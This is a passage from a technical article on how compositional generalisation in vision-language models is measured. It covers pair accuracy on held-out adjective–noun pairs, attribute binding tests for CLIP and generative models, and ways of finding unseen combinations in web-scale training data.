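The accuracy gap between seen and novel pairs is much larger when both words must be right. Xu and colleagues trained VL-BERT from random weights on COCO photographs and had it fill in hidden word pairs such as "blue bus". It got the noun right in 60.03% of seen pairs and 50.74% of novel pairs, a gap of about 9 percentage points. It got both words right in 32.45% of seen pairs but only 7.73% of novel pairs, a gap of about 25 points. A researcher who scored only the nouns would conclude that the model handles new combinations fairly well.

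### Hiding only word pairs

Xu and colleagues built two datasets, CompCOCO and CompFlickr, in which the hidden words are always an adjective–noun or noun–verb pair, never a phrase like "the car".

They found the pairs by running the Stanza parser over the captions and applying rules to the grammatical links. The rules for adjectives cover "a black cat", "a brown and black horse" and "the bus is blue". The rules for verbs cover "an airplane flying through the air", "an airplane that is landing" and "a kitten is sitting in a dish". Jin and colleagues searched by word order, which finds "a blue bus" but would miss the colour in "the bus is blue".

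Each dataset has four parts: a training set without the 24 held-out pairs, a validation set with both seen and novel pairs, a test set of seen pairs, and a test set of novel pairs. The validation set is used to adjust settings and choose the final version of each model. In CompFlickr, the novel pairs in the validation set come from the same 24 as those in the test set, so this choice may favour a version that happens to do well on those pairs.

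Instead of log-perplexity, Xu and colleagues report three kinds of accuracy. Noun accuracy is the share of items with the right noun, attribute accuracy is the share with the right adjective or verb, and pair accuracy is the share with both. These are the results for VL-BERT trained from scratch:

| Dataset | Measure | Seen pairs | Novel pairs | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CompCOCO | Noun accuracy | 60.03% | 50.74% | 9.3 points |
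| CompCOCO | Attribute accuracy | 49.06% | 25.88% | 23.2 points |
| CompCOCO | Pair accuracy | 32.45% | 7.73% | 24.7 points |
| CompFlickr | Noun accuracy | 52.53% | 65.21% | −12.7 points |
| CompFlickr | Attribute accuracy | 42.72% | 17.53% | 25.2 points |
| CompFlickr | Pair accuracy | 24.34% | 6.04% | 18.3 points |

Scoring only nouns would reverse the conclusion on CompFlickr, because the model is more accurate on nouns in novel pairs than in seen pairs. The novel pairs probably have easier nouns. Children and dogs account for 187 of the 254 test captions, while the seen pairs cover a wider range of subjects. The model recognises the child or dog but usually gives the wrong adjective or verb.

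LXMERT, the other network in the study, shows the same pattern. On CompCOCO its gap is 6.9 points for nouns and 26.0 for pairs, and on CompFlickr it also does better on the nouns in novel pairs.

Attribute accuracy reveals most of the problem on CompCOCO, but it can count a wrong combination as correct. If the model fills in "white dog" for a photograph of a white horse, it gets credit for "white" even though the pair is wrong.

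### Why 32% is not a low score

Even on seen pairs, the model gets both words right only about a third of the time. One reason is that a prediction counts as correct only if it matches the words of one caption. If the caption describes a small brown dog as "a brown dog", a model that fills in "small dog" is marked wrong, although its description is true. Nouns are less affected because caption writers use them more consistently.

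The problem may be worse for novel pairs. A model trained without "brown dog" has still learned "small dog", so when a brown dog is also small, the model can give the familiar and true answer "small" instead of the expected "brown". Masked prediction prevents the model from leaving the adjective out, as captioning models often do, but the model can still choose a different true adjective. A tester could reduce the problem by limiting the model's choices to colours when the hidden adjective is a colour.

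The seen and novel test sets also contain different words, so the 25-point gap doesn't measure composition alone. About a quarter of the novel test captions in CompCOCO involve "big" or "small", which models do poorly on even after training on the pairs. A comparison with seen pairs that use the same words, like Jin and colleagues' but with pair accuracy, would be more informative, though Xu and colleagues don't report one.

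### Does recognising the noun help with the adjective?

On novel pairs, VL-BERT gets both words right less often than its scores on the separate words would lead us to expect. If getting the noun right had no bearing on getting the attribute word right, pair accuracy would be the product of the two word accuracies:

$$P(\text{both right}) = P(\text{attribute right}) \times P(\text{noun right})$$

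*When Can LLM Reasoning Reliably Reuse Intermediate Results?* (2026) gives two assumptions behind this kind of formula when a language model must solve two problems in one attempt. Each problem must be as easy in combination as alone, and success on one must be independent of success on the other. The first assumption does not matter here, because both word accuracies come from test items that hide the two words together. Any difference between the product and the actual pair accuracy must therefore come from a dependence between the two words.

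The expected values below are calculations from the published accuracies of the models trained from scratch, not results that Xu and colleagues report.

| Model and dataset | Seen, expected | Seen, actual | Novel, expected | Novel, actual |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VL-BERT, CompCOCO | 29.5% | 32.5% | 13.1% | 7.7% |
| LXMERT, CompCOCO | 31.2% | 34.1% | 14.5% | 8.1% |
| VL-BERT, CompFlickr | 22.4% | 24.3% | 11.4% | 6.0% |
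| LXMERT, CompFlickr | 20.5% | 22.7% | 11.2% | 5.1% |

In all four cases, the models do slightly better than expected on seen pairs and only about half as well as expected on novel ones.

The same accuracies show that, on seen pairs in CompCOCO, VL-BERT gets the attribute word right 54% of the time when it gets the noun right and 42% of the time when it gets the noun wrong. On novel pairs, the figures are 15% and 37%. So for a novel pair such as "white horse", the model is less likely to fill in "white" correctly when it gets "horse" right than when it fills in the wrong noun.

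We would expect this from a model that relies on familiar pairs, which can get either word right but rarely both. If it recognises a horse, it tends to choose an adjective that went with "horse" in training, such as "brown". If it recognises the colour white, it tends to choose a noun that went with "white", such as "dog".

Differences in difficulty between pairs could produce the same numbers, however. Suppose that half of the test items have a noun that is hard to recognise and an easy attribute word, and the other half have an easy noun and a hard attribute word:

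| Test items | Attribute accuracy | Noun accuracy | Pair accuracy if independent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hard noun, easy attribute word | 46% | 24% | 11.0% |
| Easy noun, hard attribute word | 6% | 77% | 4.6% |
| All items | 26% | 50.5% | 7.8% |

Within each half, the two words are independent, and the model doesn't tend to fall back on familiar pairs. Yet the overall pair accuracy is 7.8%, well below the 13.1% we get by multiplying the overall word accuracies. These invented numbers are close to VL-BERT's real ones.

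Some of the 24 pairs seem to fit this description. Cats are easy to recognise, but whether people will call a cat "big" is hard to predict. On a larger scale, *Scalable Evaluation and Neural Models for Compositional Generalization* (2025) reports that some combinations of properties are much harder than others, and that most of the models tested fail on the same ones. In the MPI3D dataset, for example, new combinations of size and height are especially difficult. That study used simpler images and combined two properties of a scene rather than an adjective and a noun, so it supports the general point but doesn't show which word pairs are hard.

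A researcher could separate the two explanations by repeating the calculation for each pair. If the model gets both words of "black cat" right less often than the product of its accuracies on "black" and "cat" in those same test items, differences between pairs cannot explain the shortfall. CompCOCO has 940 test captions for "black cat", which should be enough. It has only 108 for "big cat", and at an accuracy of 8% the model would get about nine of them right, too few for a clear answer. Xu and colleagues publish the number of test captions for each pair but not the scores, so their results don't settle the question.

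### Retrieving similar examples

The best result on novel pairs in CompCOCO is a pair accuracy of 13.50% with VL-BERT and 13.79% with LXMERT. Both come from MetaReVision, the retrieval method that Xu and colleagues developed. It has five steps:

1. Train a network to fill in hidden word pairs. For each hidden word, the network computes a vector that represents what it has inferred from the image and the visible text.
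2. Store these vectors in a database, along with the training captions and photographs they came from.
3. Choose a word pair from the training data as a practice question, and retrieve examples whose vectors are most similar to those of its hidden words.
4. Update the model on the retrieved examples, then test it on the practice question. Use the error to improve the weights it started from, so that a few updates will be enough for a new question.
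5. For each test item, retrieve new examples, make 20 updates, and choose the answer from the words in those examples.

The fourth step is a form of *meta-learning*, which means training a model to learn quickly from a few examples. Let $\theta$ be the starting weights, $S$ the retrieved examples, $Q$ the practice question, $\mathcal{L}$ the error and $\alpha$ the size of an update. The model first computes temporary weights

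$$\theta' = \theta - \alpha \nabla_\theta \mathcal{L}(\theta, S)$$

and the training then adjusts $\theta$ to reduce $\mathcal{L}(\theta', Q)$, the error that the temporary weights make on the practice question.

Xu and colleagues also tested simpler versions of the method, which show where the improvement comes from. These are the results for VL-BERT on CompCOCO:

| Method | Pair accuracy, novel | Attribute accuracy, novel | Noun accuracy, novel | Pair accuracy, seen |
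|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trained from scratch | 7.73% | 25.88% | 50.74% | 32.45% |
| Meta-learning, no retrieval at test time | 9.03% | 27.08% | 50.04% | 32.23% |
| Retrieval of the four most similar words | 11.15% | 29.84% | 50.17% | 32.27% |
| Retrieval of four different words | 13.50% | 31.85% | 50.92% | 32.46% |

Pair accuracy rose by three quarters but noun accuracy rose by only 0.2 points, so scoring nouns alone would have hidden almost all of this improvement. The share of correct nouns with the correct attribute word rose from 15% to 27%. The gap between seen and novel pairs shrank from 24.7 to 19.0 points, so most of the gap remains even with the best method.

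Retrieving four different words works better than retrieving the four most similar ones, which can include the same word several times. The model can only output a word it has retrieved, so repeats leave it fewer words to choose from. In one printed example for "blue bus", the retrieved words include "bus" but not "blue", so the model cannot get the pair right.

When the retrieved examples always included the correct words, LXMERT's pair accuracy on novel pairs rose from 13.79% to 24.41%. Poor retrieval therefore causes much of the remaining problem, but not all of it. Even with both correct words on a short list, the model scored about 10 points lower than it did on seen pairs without this help.

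These improvements may not all come from better composition. Choosing from a short list of words is easier than choosing from the whole vocabulary, as the models trained from scratch had to do. The database may also have contained held-out pairs, as the printed examples suggest. Neither problem affects the comparison of noun, attribute and pair accuracy for the models trained from scratch.

### How many examples are behind these scores?

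CompCOCO has about 8,500 test captions for the 24 novel pairs, and CompFlickr has 254. With 8,500 captions, the random error in a pair accuracy of 7.73% is well under one percentage point, so the choice of test photographs probably doesn't explain the gap or MetaReVision's improvement. Retraining the same model could change the score somewhat, and Xu and colleagues don't report how much results vary between training runs.

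Xu and colleagues write that they used COCO's 2014 split, which has 82,783 training and 40,504 validation photographs, but they give its size as 103,175 and 15,112. However, their counts for individual pairs match the 2014 validation set, which Nikolaus and colleagues also used.

The CompFlickr scores are much less reliable. Besides the eight pairs with no test photographs, five have just one: "big truck", "big cat", "small table", "black cat" and "red bus". The first three pairs below account for 90 of the 141 photographs:

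| Held-out pair | Test photographs | Test captions |
|---|---|---|
| child holds | 35 | 60 |
| brown dog | 29 | 58 |
| child stands | 26 | 36 |
| small dog | 17 | 33 |
| woman rides | 9 | 23 |
| The other 11 pairs with any photographs | 25 | 44 |
| The other 8 pairs | 0 | 0 |

If every caption counts equally, a model that always got "brown dog" right and failed on everything else would score 23%, twice the best CompFlickr result of 11.50%. We would learn almost nothing from that score about the other 23 pairs. The improvement from 6.04% to 11.50% with VL-BERT corresponds to only about 14 more correct captions.

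Captions of the same photograph also aren't independent evidence. If the model fails to detect that a dog is brown, it will probably fail on every caption that calls the dog brown. *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (2025) warns that the usual formula for error bars is unreliable for tests with fewer than a few hundred items, including tests with related items like these. The formula relies on the central limit theorem, under which averages of many independent results follow a bell curve.

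CompFlickr is therefore mainly useful for showing that noun accuracy can lead to the wrong conclusion. It has too little data to rank methods or measure the gap precisely. CompCOCO has enough photographs for both, but it covers only 24 pairs, and more photographs of white horses would not show how a model handles "yellow horse" or "dog swims".

### Verbs and nouns in kitchen videos

Requiring both words to be correct also reveals a large gap on other data. In *Learning to Learn Words from Visual Scenes*, Surís, Epstein and colleagues (2019) hid a verb and a noun in descriptions from Flickr30k and EPIC-Kitchens. EPIC-Kitchens has 39,594 video clips of people working in 32 home kitchens, with short narrations. Its word pairs are usually a verb and an object, such as "stir pasta", whereas the verbs in CompCOCO describe what the noun is doing, as in "bird flies".

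On EPIC-Kitchens, Surís and colleagues withheld about 400 verb–noun combinations from training, roughly 10% of the total. That is far more than the 24 in the COCO split, but they also withheld some words completely. Of the 20 most common withheld combinations, 12 contain a word that never occurs in training, such as "oven" in "open oven" or "hand" in "wash hand". They describe the scores below as covering only nouns and verbs seen in training, so those 12 combinations should be excluded.

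The paper that introduces EXPERT compares the model with several versions of BERT. EXPERT trains on small groups of examples, where it fills in a hidden word by pointing to the same word in another example. It also learns to predict words directly, and it is tested on word pairs with no other examples to point to. Any advantage over BERT must therefore come from its training, whereas MetaReVision also gets help during the test.

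| Model | EPIC-Kitchens, seen | EPIC-Kitchens, novel | Flickr30k, seen | Flickr30k, novel |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT, text only, from scratch | 34.3% | 17.7% | 43.4% | 39.4% |
| BERT with images | 56.1% | 37.6% | 45.0% | 42.0% |
| EXPERT | 63.5% | 53.0% | 48.7% | 47.1% |
| BERT, text only, pretrained | 39.8% | 20.7% | 48.8% | 47.2% |

These scores are not comparable with those on CompCOCO and CompFlickr, because Surís and colleagues count a word as correct if it is among the model's five most likely choices. A model that ranks "brown" first and "white" second for a white horse would get credit from Surís and colleagues but not from Xu and colleagues. This may be one reason the models lose a smaller share of their accuracy on novel pairs.

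On EPIC-Kitchens, EXPERT's accuracy is 10.5 points lower on novel pairs than on seen ones, compared with a gap of 18.5 points for BERT with images. But this advantage depends on giving the models boxes around the objects. Without boxes, EXPERT scored 40.9% on seen pairs and 34.4% on novel ones, while BERT scored 35.7% and 30.0%. EXPERT was still more accurate, but its gap of 6.5 points was slightly larger than BERT's 5.7. BERT's gap shrank because its score on seen pairs fell by 20 points, not because it got better at new combinations. The gap is therefore hard to interpret without both scores.

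On Flickr30k, all the gaps are between 1.6 and 4.0 points, which seems to contradict the 18-point gap on CompFlickr. Besides the more generous scoring, the gaps may be smaller because the withheld combinations were less new than they appear. The withheld verbs include "flying" and "looking", which suggests that Surís and colleagues treated different forms of a verb as different words. The withheld nouns include "a", "the" and "big", so the software that labelled the words also made mistakes.

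The text-only results suggest another reason. Without images, pretrained BERT scored 47.2% on novel pairs in Flickr30k, about the same as EXPERT with images. Its pretraining text probably contained many of the withheld pairs, and the rest of the caption gives further clues. Even BERT trained from scratch on captions alone scored 39.4%. On EPIC-Kitchens, where the short narrations give fewer clues, the same text-only model scored less than half as much on novel pairs as BERT with images.

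Hiding both words of a pair therefore doesn't guarantee that a model needs the photograph to predict them. Xu and colleagues don't report a text-only model, so it is unclear how much of the 32.45% on seen pairs, or even the 7.73% on novel ones, VL-BERT could have achieved from the captions alone.

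## Is a phrase about one object ever enough?

A phrase about one object can test whether a model combines two words, but only if the picture contains a second object and the wrong answers mix up the two objects' properties. Otherwise, the model can match the phrase by recognising each word separately, as VSE++ could when it ranked captions for photographs of white horses. For example, if a picture shows only a red cube, a model that detects red and a cube shape can choose "red cube" over "blue cube" and "red sphere" without connecting the colour to the shape.

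Binding becomes necessary once the picture also contains a blue sphere. "A red cube and a blue sphere" is now correct, and "a blue cube and a red sphere" is wrong, but the two captions contain the same words. To a model that keeps only an unordered set of the words it detects, they are identical:

$$\{\text{red}, \text{cube}, \text{blue}, \text{sphere}\} = \{\text{blue}, \text{cube}, \text{red}, \text{sphere}\}$$

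Such a model can only guess. Adding up a vector for each word doesn't help, because a sum is the same in any order.

The captions can each mention just one object. For the same picture, a tester can offer "red cube" and "blue cube". Something in the picture is blue and something is a cube, so a model with only a set of words cannot rule out "blue cube".

The second object can also be the same kind as the first. If a picture shows a white horse standing and a brown horse lying down, "a white horse lying down" is false even though every word applies to at least one of the horses. *What do MLLMs know about 'Waldo'?* (2026) uses scenes full of look-alike objects for this reason, and a description is correct only if all its attributes belong to the same object.

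### CLIP with one object and with two

The best-known experiment on this question is in *Does CLIP Bind Concepts?* (Lewis, Nayak and colleagues, 2024). Like VSE++, CLIP is a *dual encoder*, which turns images and captions into vectors separately before comparing them. It learned from 400 million images with text. The paper's first version came out in 2022, so the results are now old, but few later experiments vary both binding and the novelty of the pairs.

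They generated pictures of cubes, spheres and cylinders in eight colours. For each picture, the model chose from five phrases, one of them correct. The three tests differ in what the picture shows:

- **One object.** The picture shows, for example, a red cube, and the wrong phrases are other combinations of colour and shape.
- **Two objects.** The picture shows, for example, a red cube and a yellow sphere. If "red cube" is the correct phrase, the wrong ones include "red sphere" and "yellow cube", plus two chosen at random.
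- **Relations.** The picture shows two shapes, and the correct phrase gives their positions, such as "cylinder in front of cube". The wrong phrases include "cube in front of cylinder" and "cylinder behind cube".

The first two tests use eight held-out pairs as the final test set: green, purple, red and cyan cubes, and blue, grey, yellow and brown cylinders. They use two more, brown cubes and green cylinders, for validation, leaving 14 pairs for training. In the third test, the held-out arrangement is a cylinder in front of a cube, and the validation arrangement is a cube in front of a sphere.

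The table compares CLIP as released, CLIP after further training on these pictures (fine-tuning), and a simple model that learns a vector for each word and adds the vectors together.

| Test | Pairs or arrangements | CLIP as released | CLIP, fine-tuned | Added word vectors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One object | Training | 94.2% | 99.0% | 99.8% |
| One object | Held out | 92.4% | 78.5% | 85.2% |
| Two objects | Training | 27.0% | 86.9% | 32.5% |
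| Two objects | Held out | 31.4% | 0.25% | 21.4% |
| Relations | Training | 26.8% | 49.6% | 25.4% |
| Relations | Held out | 0.0% | 0.0% | 25.5% |

The last column shows that a model can do well on the one-object test without representing which colour belongs to which shape. The simple model adds vectors, which cannot represent this, yet it was right on 85.2% of one-object pictures of held-out pairs. With two objects, its accuracy fell to 21.4%, about what guessing among five phrases would give.

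CLIP as released scored slightly higher, at 31.4%. A model that recognised every colour and shape but couldn't bind them would rule out the two random phrases, guess among the other three, and score about 33%. CLIP's errors fit this explanation, because only 1.5% of its wrong answers had both the colour and the shape wrong.

Fine-tuning raised the score on the training pairs to 86.9% but lowered it on held-out pairs to almost zero. This is far worse than guessing, so the model must have learned something that led it to the wrong phrase. For a red cube next to a yellow sphere, the wrong phrases "red sphere" and "yellow cube" were both correct answers for other pictures in training, while the correct phrase, "red cube", never was. A model that favours phrases that were correct in training will therefore fail almost every time.

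The relations test is harder to interpret. CLIP as released scored 0.0% on the held-out arrangement, although nobody had removed that arrangement from its training, so the fine-tuned model's 0.0% is weak evidence that novelty was the problem. CLIP's errors were split exactly evenly between the phrase with the objects swapped and the phrase with the opposite relation. This would happen if CLIP always chose the same phrase, such as "cylinder behind cube", whatever the picture showed.

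### Is the pair new, and does the item need binding?

Whether a pair is new to the model and whether a test item requires binding are separate questions, although discussions of composition often merge them. The fine-tuned CLIP's scores cover all four cases:

| | No binding needed | Binding needed |
|---|---|---|
| **Seen pair** | A red sphere alone: 99.0% | A red sphere next to a yellow cube: 86.9% |
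| **Novel pair** | A red cube alone: 78.5% | A red cube next to a yellow sphere: 0.25% |

The pictures are examples, and the scores are averages over all the pairs of each kind. Novelty alone lowered the model's score by about 20 points and the need for binding alone lowered it by about 12, but together they eliminated almost all of it.

A model can pass three of the four cases without combining words in any interesting sense. If the item doesn't need binding, the model can check the picture for what each word describes separately. If the pair is familiar, the model can treat "red sphere" as a single unit learned in training. Neither shortcut works for a novel pair in a scene that needs binding. But failure in that case is hard to explain without the other three scores, because the model may be unable to bind even familiar pairs.

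The table is harder to interpret than it looks, for two reasons. The scores on seen pairs come from the training pictures, so some of the difference could be due to new pictures rather than new pairs. The "novel" pairs are also novel only in the fine-tuning data, since CLIP's pretraining data from the web probably included red cubes.

The tests on the 24 COCO pairs mostly belong in the lower left cell, because a typical test photograph of a white horse doesn't require the model to decide which of several things is white. A difficult binding problem therefore can't explain the captioning models' low scores. A model that did well on those pairs might still confuse a white horse and a brown dog with a brown horse and a white dog.

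### Phrases that don't match the picture

A tester can also make short phrases more demanding by including some that don't apply to the picture. If every phrase is guaranteed to apply, a model asked to draw a box around "a sleeping polar bear" can look for a polar bear and ignore "sleeping". Kamath, Price and colleagues removed this guarantee in *TRICD*, a test of 2,672 image-caption pairs in which the model should draw a box only if the object fits the whole description.

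The difficult part was making sure that a phrase didn't apply to a picture, because captions leave out so much. So for each surprising photograph, annotators looked for a similar one and wrote a description that was true of only one of them. The researchers then checked the results by hand.

The best model, FIBER, scored 21.5 out of 100 on average precision, the measure that DetermiNet also uses. Given the phrase "polar bear sleeping", it drew a high-confidence box around a stretching bear. When Kamath and colleagues kept only phrases that applied to the image, FIBER's top box was right for 76.0% of them, compared with 87.4% on Flickr30k. All the models they tested date from 2022 or earlier, so these scores can't be used to judge current models.

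The polar bear example shows that the model neglected the verb, but not that it failed at binding, because it only had to notice that the bear was awake. Other items require binding, such as "cat on a table" in a picture that also contains a cat somewhere else. A single TRICD score combines both kinds of item.

The Visual Two-Word Test uses even shorter phrases. A model sees a frame from a video and chooses between two phrases that differ in one word, such as "wash cup" and "fill cup". The videos come from a camera worn by a young child, and researchers use the test for models that learn from the same recordings. These are the scores that Jiang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Continual Visual and Verbal Learning Through a Child's Egocentric Input*, report, where guessing would give 50%:

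| Training | Two-Word Test | Baby Winoground |
|---|---|---|
| Shuffled recordings, up to 400 passes | 63.1% | 11.5% |
| BabyCL, recordings in order with replay | 61.0% | 12.9% |
| Simpler replay method, same amount of training | 55.4% | 8.2% |
| Recordings in order, no extra replay | 52.2% | 3.3% |

Testing "wash cup" against "fill cup" avoids the problem with "the car", because the noun is the same in both phrases and the model has to get the verb right. But the model still doesn't need to connect the verb to the cup, so BabyCL's 61.0% measures whether it can tell washing from filling. These models couldn't represent the connection anyway, because they average a phrase's words into a single vector.

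Baby Winoground, in the last column, is stricter. It adds an edited picture for which the other phrase is correct, and the model has to choose the right phrase for both pictures. BabyCL was right on 59.7% of the original pictures and 41.4% of the edited ones, but on both pictures in only 12.9% of cases. It follows that it chose the same phrase for both pictures about 75% of the time and got both wrong about 12% of the time, so it was hardly more likely to match the phrases correctly than to swap them. This doesn't show up in a test with one picture and two phrases, because a model that usually favours the more common phrase will often be right.

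### Changing one detail of the picture

If the pictures in a test with two pictures and two captions differ in many ways, a model might match "a red tin next to a blue bottle" to the right photograph because of the background. Delisle and Perona (2026), in *CompoSET*, compared earlier tests and found that in several of them about 97% of the pixels differ between the two pictures.

For CompoSET, an image generator made 80 realistic scenes and then changed one detail at a time, such as the colour of a tin or the number of cups. Each changed picture and its caption form a *foil*, and only about 8% of the pixels differ between the original picture and the changed one. One of the researchers checked every foil by hand and discarded 22.4%, which left 1,776, or about 22 per scene.

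The model gives a similarity score to each of the four combinations of picture and caption. Let $a$ and $d$ be the scores of the two correct combinations, and $b$ and $c$ those of the two wrong ones. The model passes only if

$$\min(a, d) > \max(b, c)$$

Both correct combinations must score higher than both wrong ones. Four random scores can fall in 24 orders, and the correct combinations rank first and second in four of them, so the chance level is 4/24, or 16.7%.

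None of the 22 dual encoders that Delisle and Perona tested reached that level. The best, SigLIP-2, passed 13.9% of the items, although it had passed 49.5% on BiVLC, an earlier test with the same scoring and less similar pictures. Similar pictures may not be the only reason for the drop, because CompoSET's scenes are also more cluttered, with about 21 objects on average compared with about six in BiVLC's. All the same models had already scored below chance on an older test, Winoground.

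The most useful comparison for binding is between two kinds of edit. One changes the colour of a single object, such as turning a red tin blue. The other swaps the colours of two objects, so the pictures before and after contain the same colours and objects and differ only in which colour belongs to which object.

| Model | All edits | One object changes colour | Two objects exchange colours |
|---|---|---|---|
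| CLIP (ViT-B/32) | 4.4% | 20.4% | 2.2% |
| NegCLIP | 7.0% | 30.6% | 3.2% |
| SigLIP-2 | 13.9% | 36.2% | 3.5% |
| DreamLIP | 13.7% | 52.4% | 18.6% |
| Chance | 16.7% | 16.7% | 16.7% |

All 22 models scored above chance when one object changed colour, but 21 of them scored 5.8% or less when two objects exchanged colours. The exception, DreamLIP, was trained on long, detailed captions. Both edits use the same set of scenes, so this is strong evidence that the models detect colours much better than they bind them to objects. The overall score of 13.9% obscures this difference because it also averages in edits such as moving an object, on which the models scored close to zero.

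Delisle and Perona conclude from the very low scores on exchanged colours that the models systematically prefer the wrong combination. The scores don't establish this. Suppose a model gives these similarities to two nearly identical pictures:

| | Picture with a red tin | Picture with a blue tin |
|---|---|---|
| "a red tin" | 0.31 | 0.30 |
| "a blue tin" | 0.28 | 0.29 |

Each caption scores higher with its own picture, so the model's scores reflect the change in colour. But "a red tin" scores higher than "a blue tin" for both pictures, so the model fails the item. A slight overall bias towards one caption is enough to push the pass rate far below 16.7%, and the more alike the pictures are, the smaller the bias needed. The results fit this explanation, since all 22 models were better at choosing a picture for a caption than at choosing a caption for a picture. Counting how often both wrong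 combinations score higher than both correct ones would show whether the models get the colours backwards.

NegCLIP, a version of CLIP trained to reject captions with exchanged words, scores 7.0%, compared with 4.4% for the CLIP model of the same size in the first row of the table. The training seems to have helped a little, though hardly at all with exchanged colours. Delisle and Perona say that it doesn't carry over to their pictures, but they base this on NegCLIP scoring lower than a CLIP model with a different image network and different training data.

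### Models that generate text

Dual encoders compress a whole picture into one vector before comparing it with a caption. Generative models, such as those behind chatbots, can process the picture and the words together, and many of them bind much better. Delisle and Perona gave three of them 200 of the items as a series of choices between two captions or two pictures. Claude Sonnet 4.6 passed 42.5%, Claude Haiku 4.5 13.0% and Gemini 2.5 Flash 12.0%.

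These scores are not comparable with those of the dual encoders. Each item consists of four separate choices, so random guessing would get all four right 6.25% of the time, compared with 16.7% for the dual encoders. Claude Sonnet 4.6 may also have had an advantage because it wrote the dataset's captions. The order of the options also had a large effect. When choosing between pictures, Gemini 2.5 Flash was right 76.5% of the time if the correct picture came first and 30.0% if it came second, so Delisle and Perona asked every question in both orders.

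A larger comparison comes from Sbrolli, Matteucci and Yamasaki (2026), in *Auto-Comp*. They generated pictures of two or three objects in different colours, and the model had to pick the right caption from a list in which the wrong ones assign the same colours to the wrong objects. These are the results for objects on a white background:

| Model | Two objects | Three objects |
|---|---|---|
| Chance | 50.0% | 16.7% |
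| Best of 20 dual encoders | 74.0% | 19.2% |
| Gemma 3 (12B) | 88.3% | 84.4% |
| Qwen2.5-VL (7B) | 89.9% | 89.8% |
| InternVL3 (14B) | 90.3% | 82.5% |
| People | 97.5% | 97.0% |

With three objects, the best dual encoder was barely better than chance, while all three generative models were right more than 80% of the time. These generative models are fairly small, so the dual encoders' failure doesn't extend to all models that connect images with language. Gemma's score may be slightly too high because Sbrolli and colleagues also used it to check the colours in the pictures, but this doesn't affect the other two.

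The generative models did worse when the wrong captions could also repeat a colour or an object, as in "a red cube and a red sphere". With two objects and 16 captions to choose from, the three models scored between 66.0% and 74.8%, compared with 97.5% for people. With three objects, they scored between 31.6% and 39.8%, but that test has 729 captions, and the human evaluators never had to choose from more than 50, so the two-object result is better evidence that these models still bind less reliably than people.

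High accuracy on long captions can also be misleading about binding. In *Where Does Composition Break?*, Gandhi, Olcay and colleagues (2026) tested models on single facts, such as "there is a dark brown sofa", and on the same facts within a full caption. Four generative models got 86% to 90% of the single facts right and lost less than 2% of that accuracy, on average, in the full captions. But each wrong caption replaces a word with one that doesn't apply to anything listed in the scene, so a model can reject it by detecting that nothing in the picture matches the new word. The test does show that recognition gets worse as descriptions grow, since even the generative models became less accurate on attributes as the number of attributes in the caption increased.

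Exchanging words doesn't guarantee a good foil either, because the result may be absurd. *What Does Hard-Negative Fine-Tuning Teach Multimodal Large Language Models?* (Chodavarapu, 2026) includes questions with wrong answers such as "the pants are wearing the man". Six generative models answered 66% to 95% of 500 such questions correctly when a plain grey image replaced the picture. Questions about colour, where one wrong answer was usually the colour of another object in the scene, depended much more on the picture. LLaVA-NeXT scored 79.0% on these with the picture and 40.0% without it, compared with 33.3% for guessing. Sbrolli and colleagues made a similar check on their exchanged colours. A language model given only the captions chose correctly 51.2% of the time with two objects, which is about chance.

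## Can pairs be held out from models trained on web data?

To hold a pair such as "white horse" out of a model that has already been trained, researchers would have to remove the pair from the data and train the model again. That is too expensive for most research groups when the data come from the whole web. Hundreds of millions of web captions almost certainly include some that mention white horses, so a correct answer from a model trained on them doesn't show that it combined the two words. Outsiders often can't check whether a pair was in the training data. OpenAI, for example, never released the data it used to train its original CLIP models.

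Researchers have tried three substitutes for holding pairs out. Some search a public training corpus and test only the combinations it lacks. Others generate pictures of things that are unlikely to appear on the web. Still others stop dividing pairs into seen and novel, and measure how often two words occur together in the training data.

### Searching the training data

When the training data are public, a tester can filter the test set instead of changing the model. Wiedemer, Sharma and colleagues (2025) did this in *Pretraining Frequency Predicts Compositional Generalization of CLIP on Real-World Tasks*, using CLIP models trained on five datasets ranging from 3 million to 400 million captioned images. The models had to find the right photograph for a caption, or the right caption for a photograph, in test sets from COCO and Flickr30k.

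The search covered 945 nouns from the test captions. A training example counts as containing an object only if the caption names it and an image-tagging network also detects it in the picture. Let $\mathcal{D}$ be the training data and $x$ a test item. The co-occurrence frequency of the objects in $x$ is

$$f_\cap(x) = |\{d \in \mathcal{D} : o \in d \text{ for every object } o \text{ in } x\}|$$

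A test item is an unseen combination if $f_\cap(x) = 0$ and each of its objects occurs somewhere in the training data. The conditions are the same as for an ordinary compositional split, but the tester applies them after training.

The models did almost as well on unseen combinations as on known ones. When they searched for photographs, there was little difference in how often the right one was among their top ten choices. When they searched for captions, the difference was slightly larger. What did predict success was how often the training data contained the individual objects. For an item with $n$ objects, Wiedemer and colleagues used the geometric mean of their frequencies:

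$$f_{\text{avg}}(x) = \left(\prod_{o \in x} f(o)\right)^{1/n}$$

This average gives a rare object a lot of weight. If one object occurs a million times and the other 100 times, the geometric mean is 10,000, the same as for two objects that each occur 10,000 times. The ordinary mean would be 500,050, almost the same as if the rare object never occurred. Wiedemer and colleagues conclude that CLIP learns each object independently, and that in a new combination it is weakest on the object it has seen least.

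The unseen combinations may be less new than this definition suggests. Between 17% and 44% of the test items counted as new when the model searched for photographs, but between 89% and 98% did when it searched for captions. Wiedemer and colleagues explain that many photographs contain background objects that captions mention inconsistently. A photograph with six detected objects counts as new unless a single training example has all six in both its caption and its picture, even if the model has seen every pair among the six many times. They leave the question of partial combinations open.

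Incomplete captions also cause the same kind of leak as in the COCO split. The rule misses any object that a caption leaves out, so some combinations in the unseen group have appeared in training pictures. This makes the two groups more alike than they should be.

Retrieval is also an easy test of combination, as VSE++'s results on the 24 COCO pairs suggested. Wiedemer and colleagues justify their formula with the example of a search engine that finds all pictures of one object and then keeps those that also show the other, without checking how the objects relate. They expect their results to extend to attributes in scenes with a single object, but not necessarily to binding in scenes with several.

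The method will also become harder to use as training corpora grow, because the share of combinations missing from the training data generally falls.

### Generating pictures of unlikely things

An image generator can supply combinations that photographs lack. Abbasi, Rohban and Soleymani Baghshah (2024), in *Deciphering the Role of Representation Disentanglement*, paired 140 attributes with the 1,000 object classes of ImageNet, a standard collection for image recognition, and generated pictures of all 140,000 pairs. They then applied three filters:

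1. People checked each picture and removed it if the object or the attribute was missing.
2. A search of several public training collections removed every pair whose two words occurred in the same caption, even if one didn't describe the other.
3. Another search found the training pictures most similar to each generated one, and people removed the pairs with close matches.

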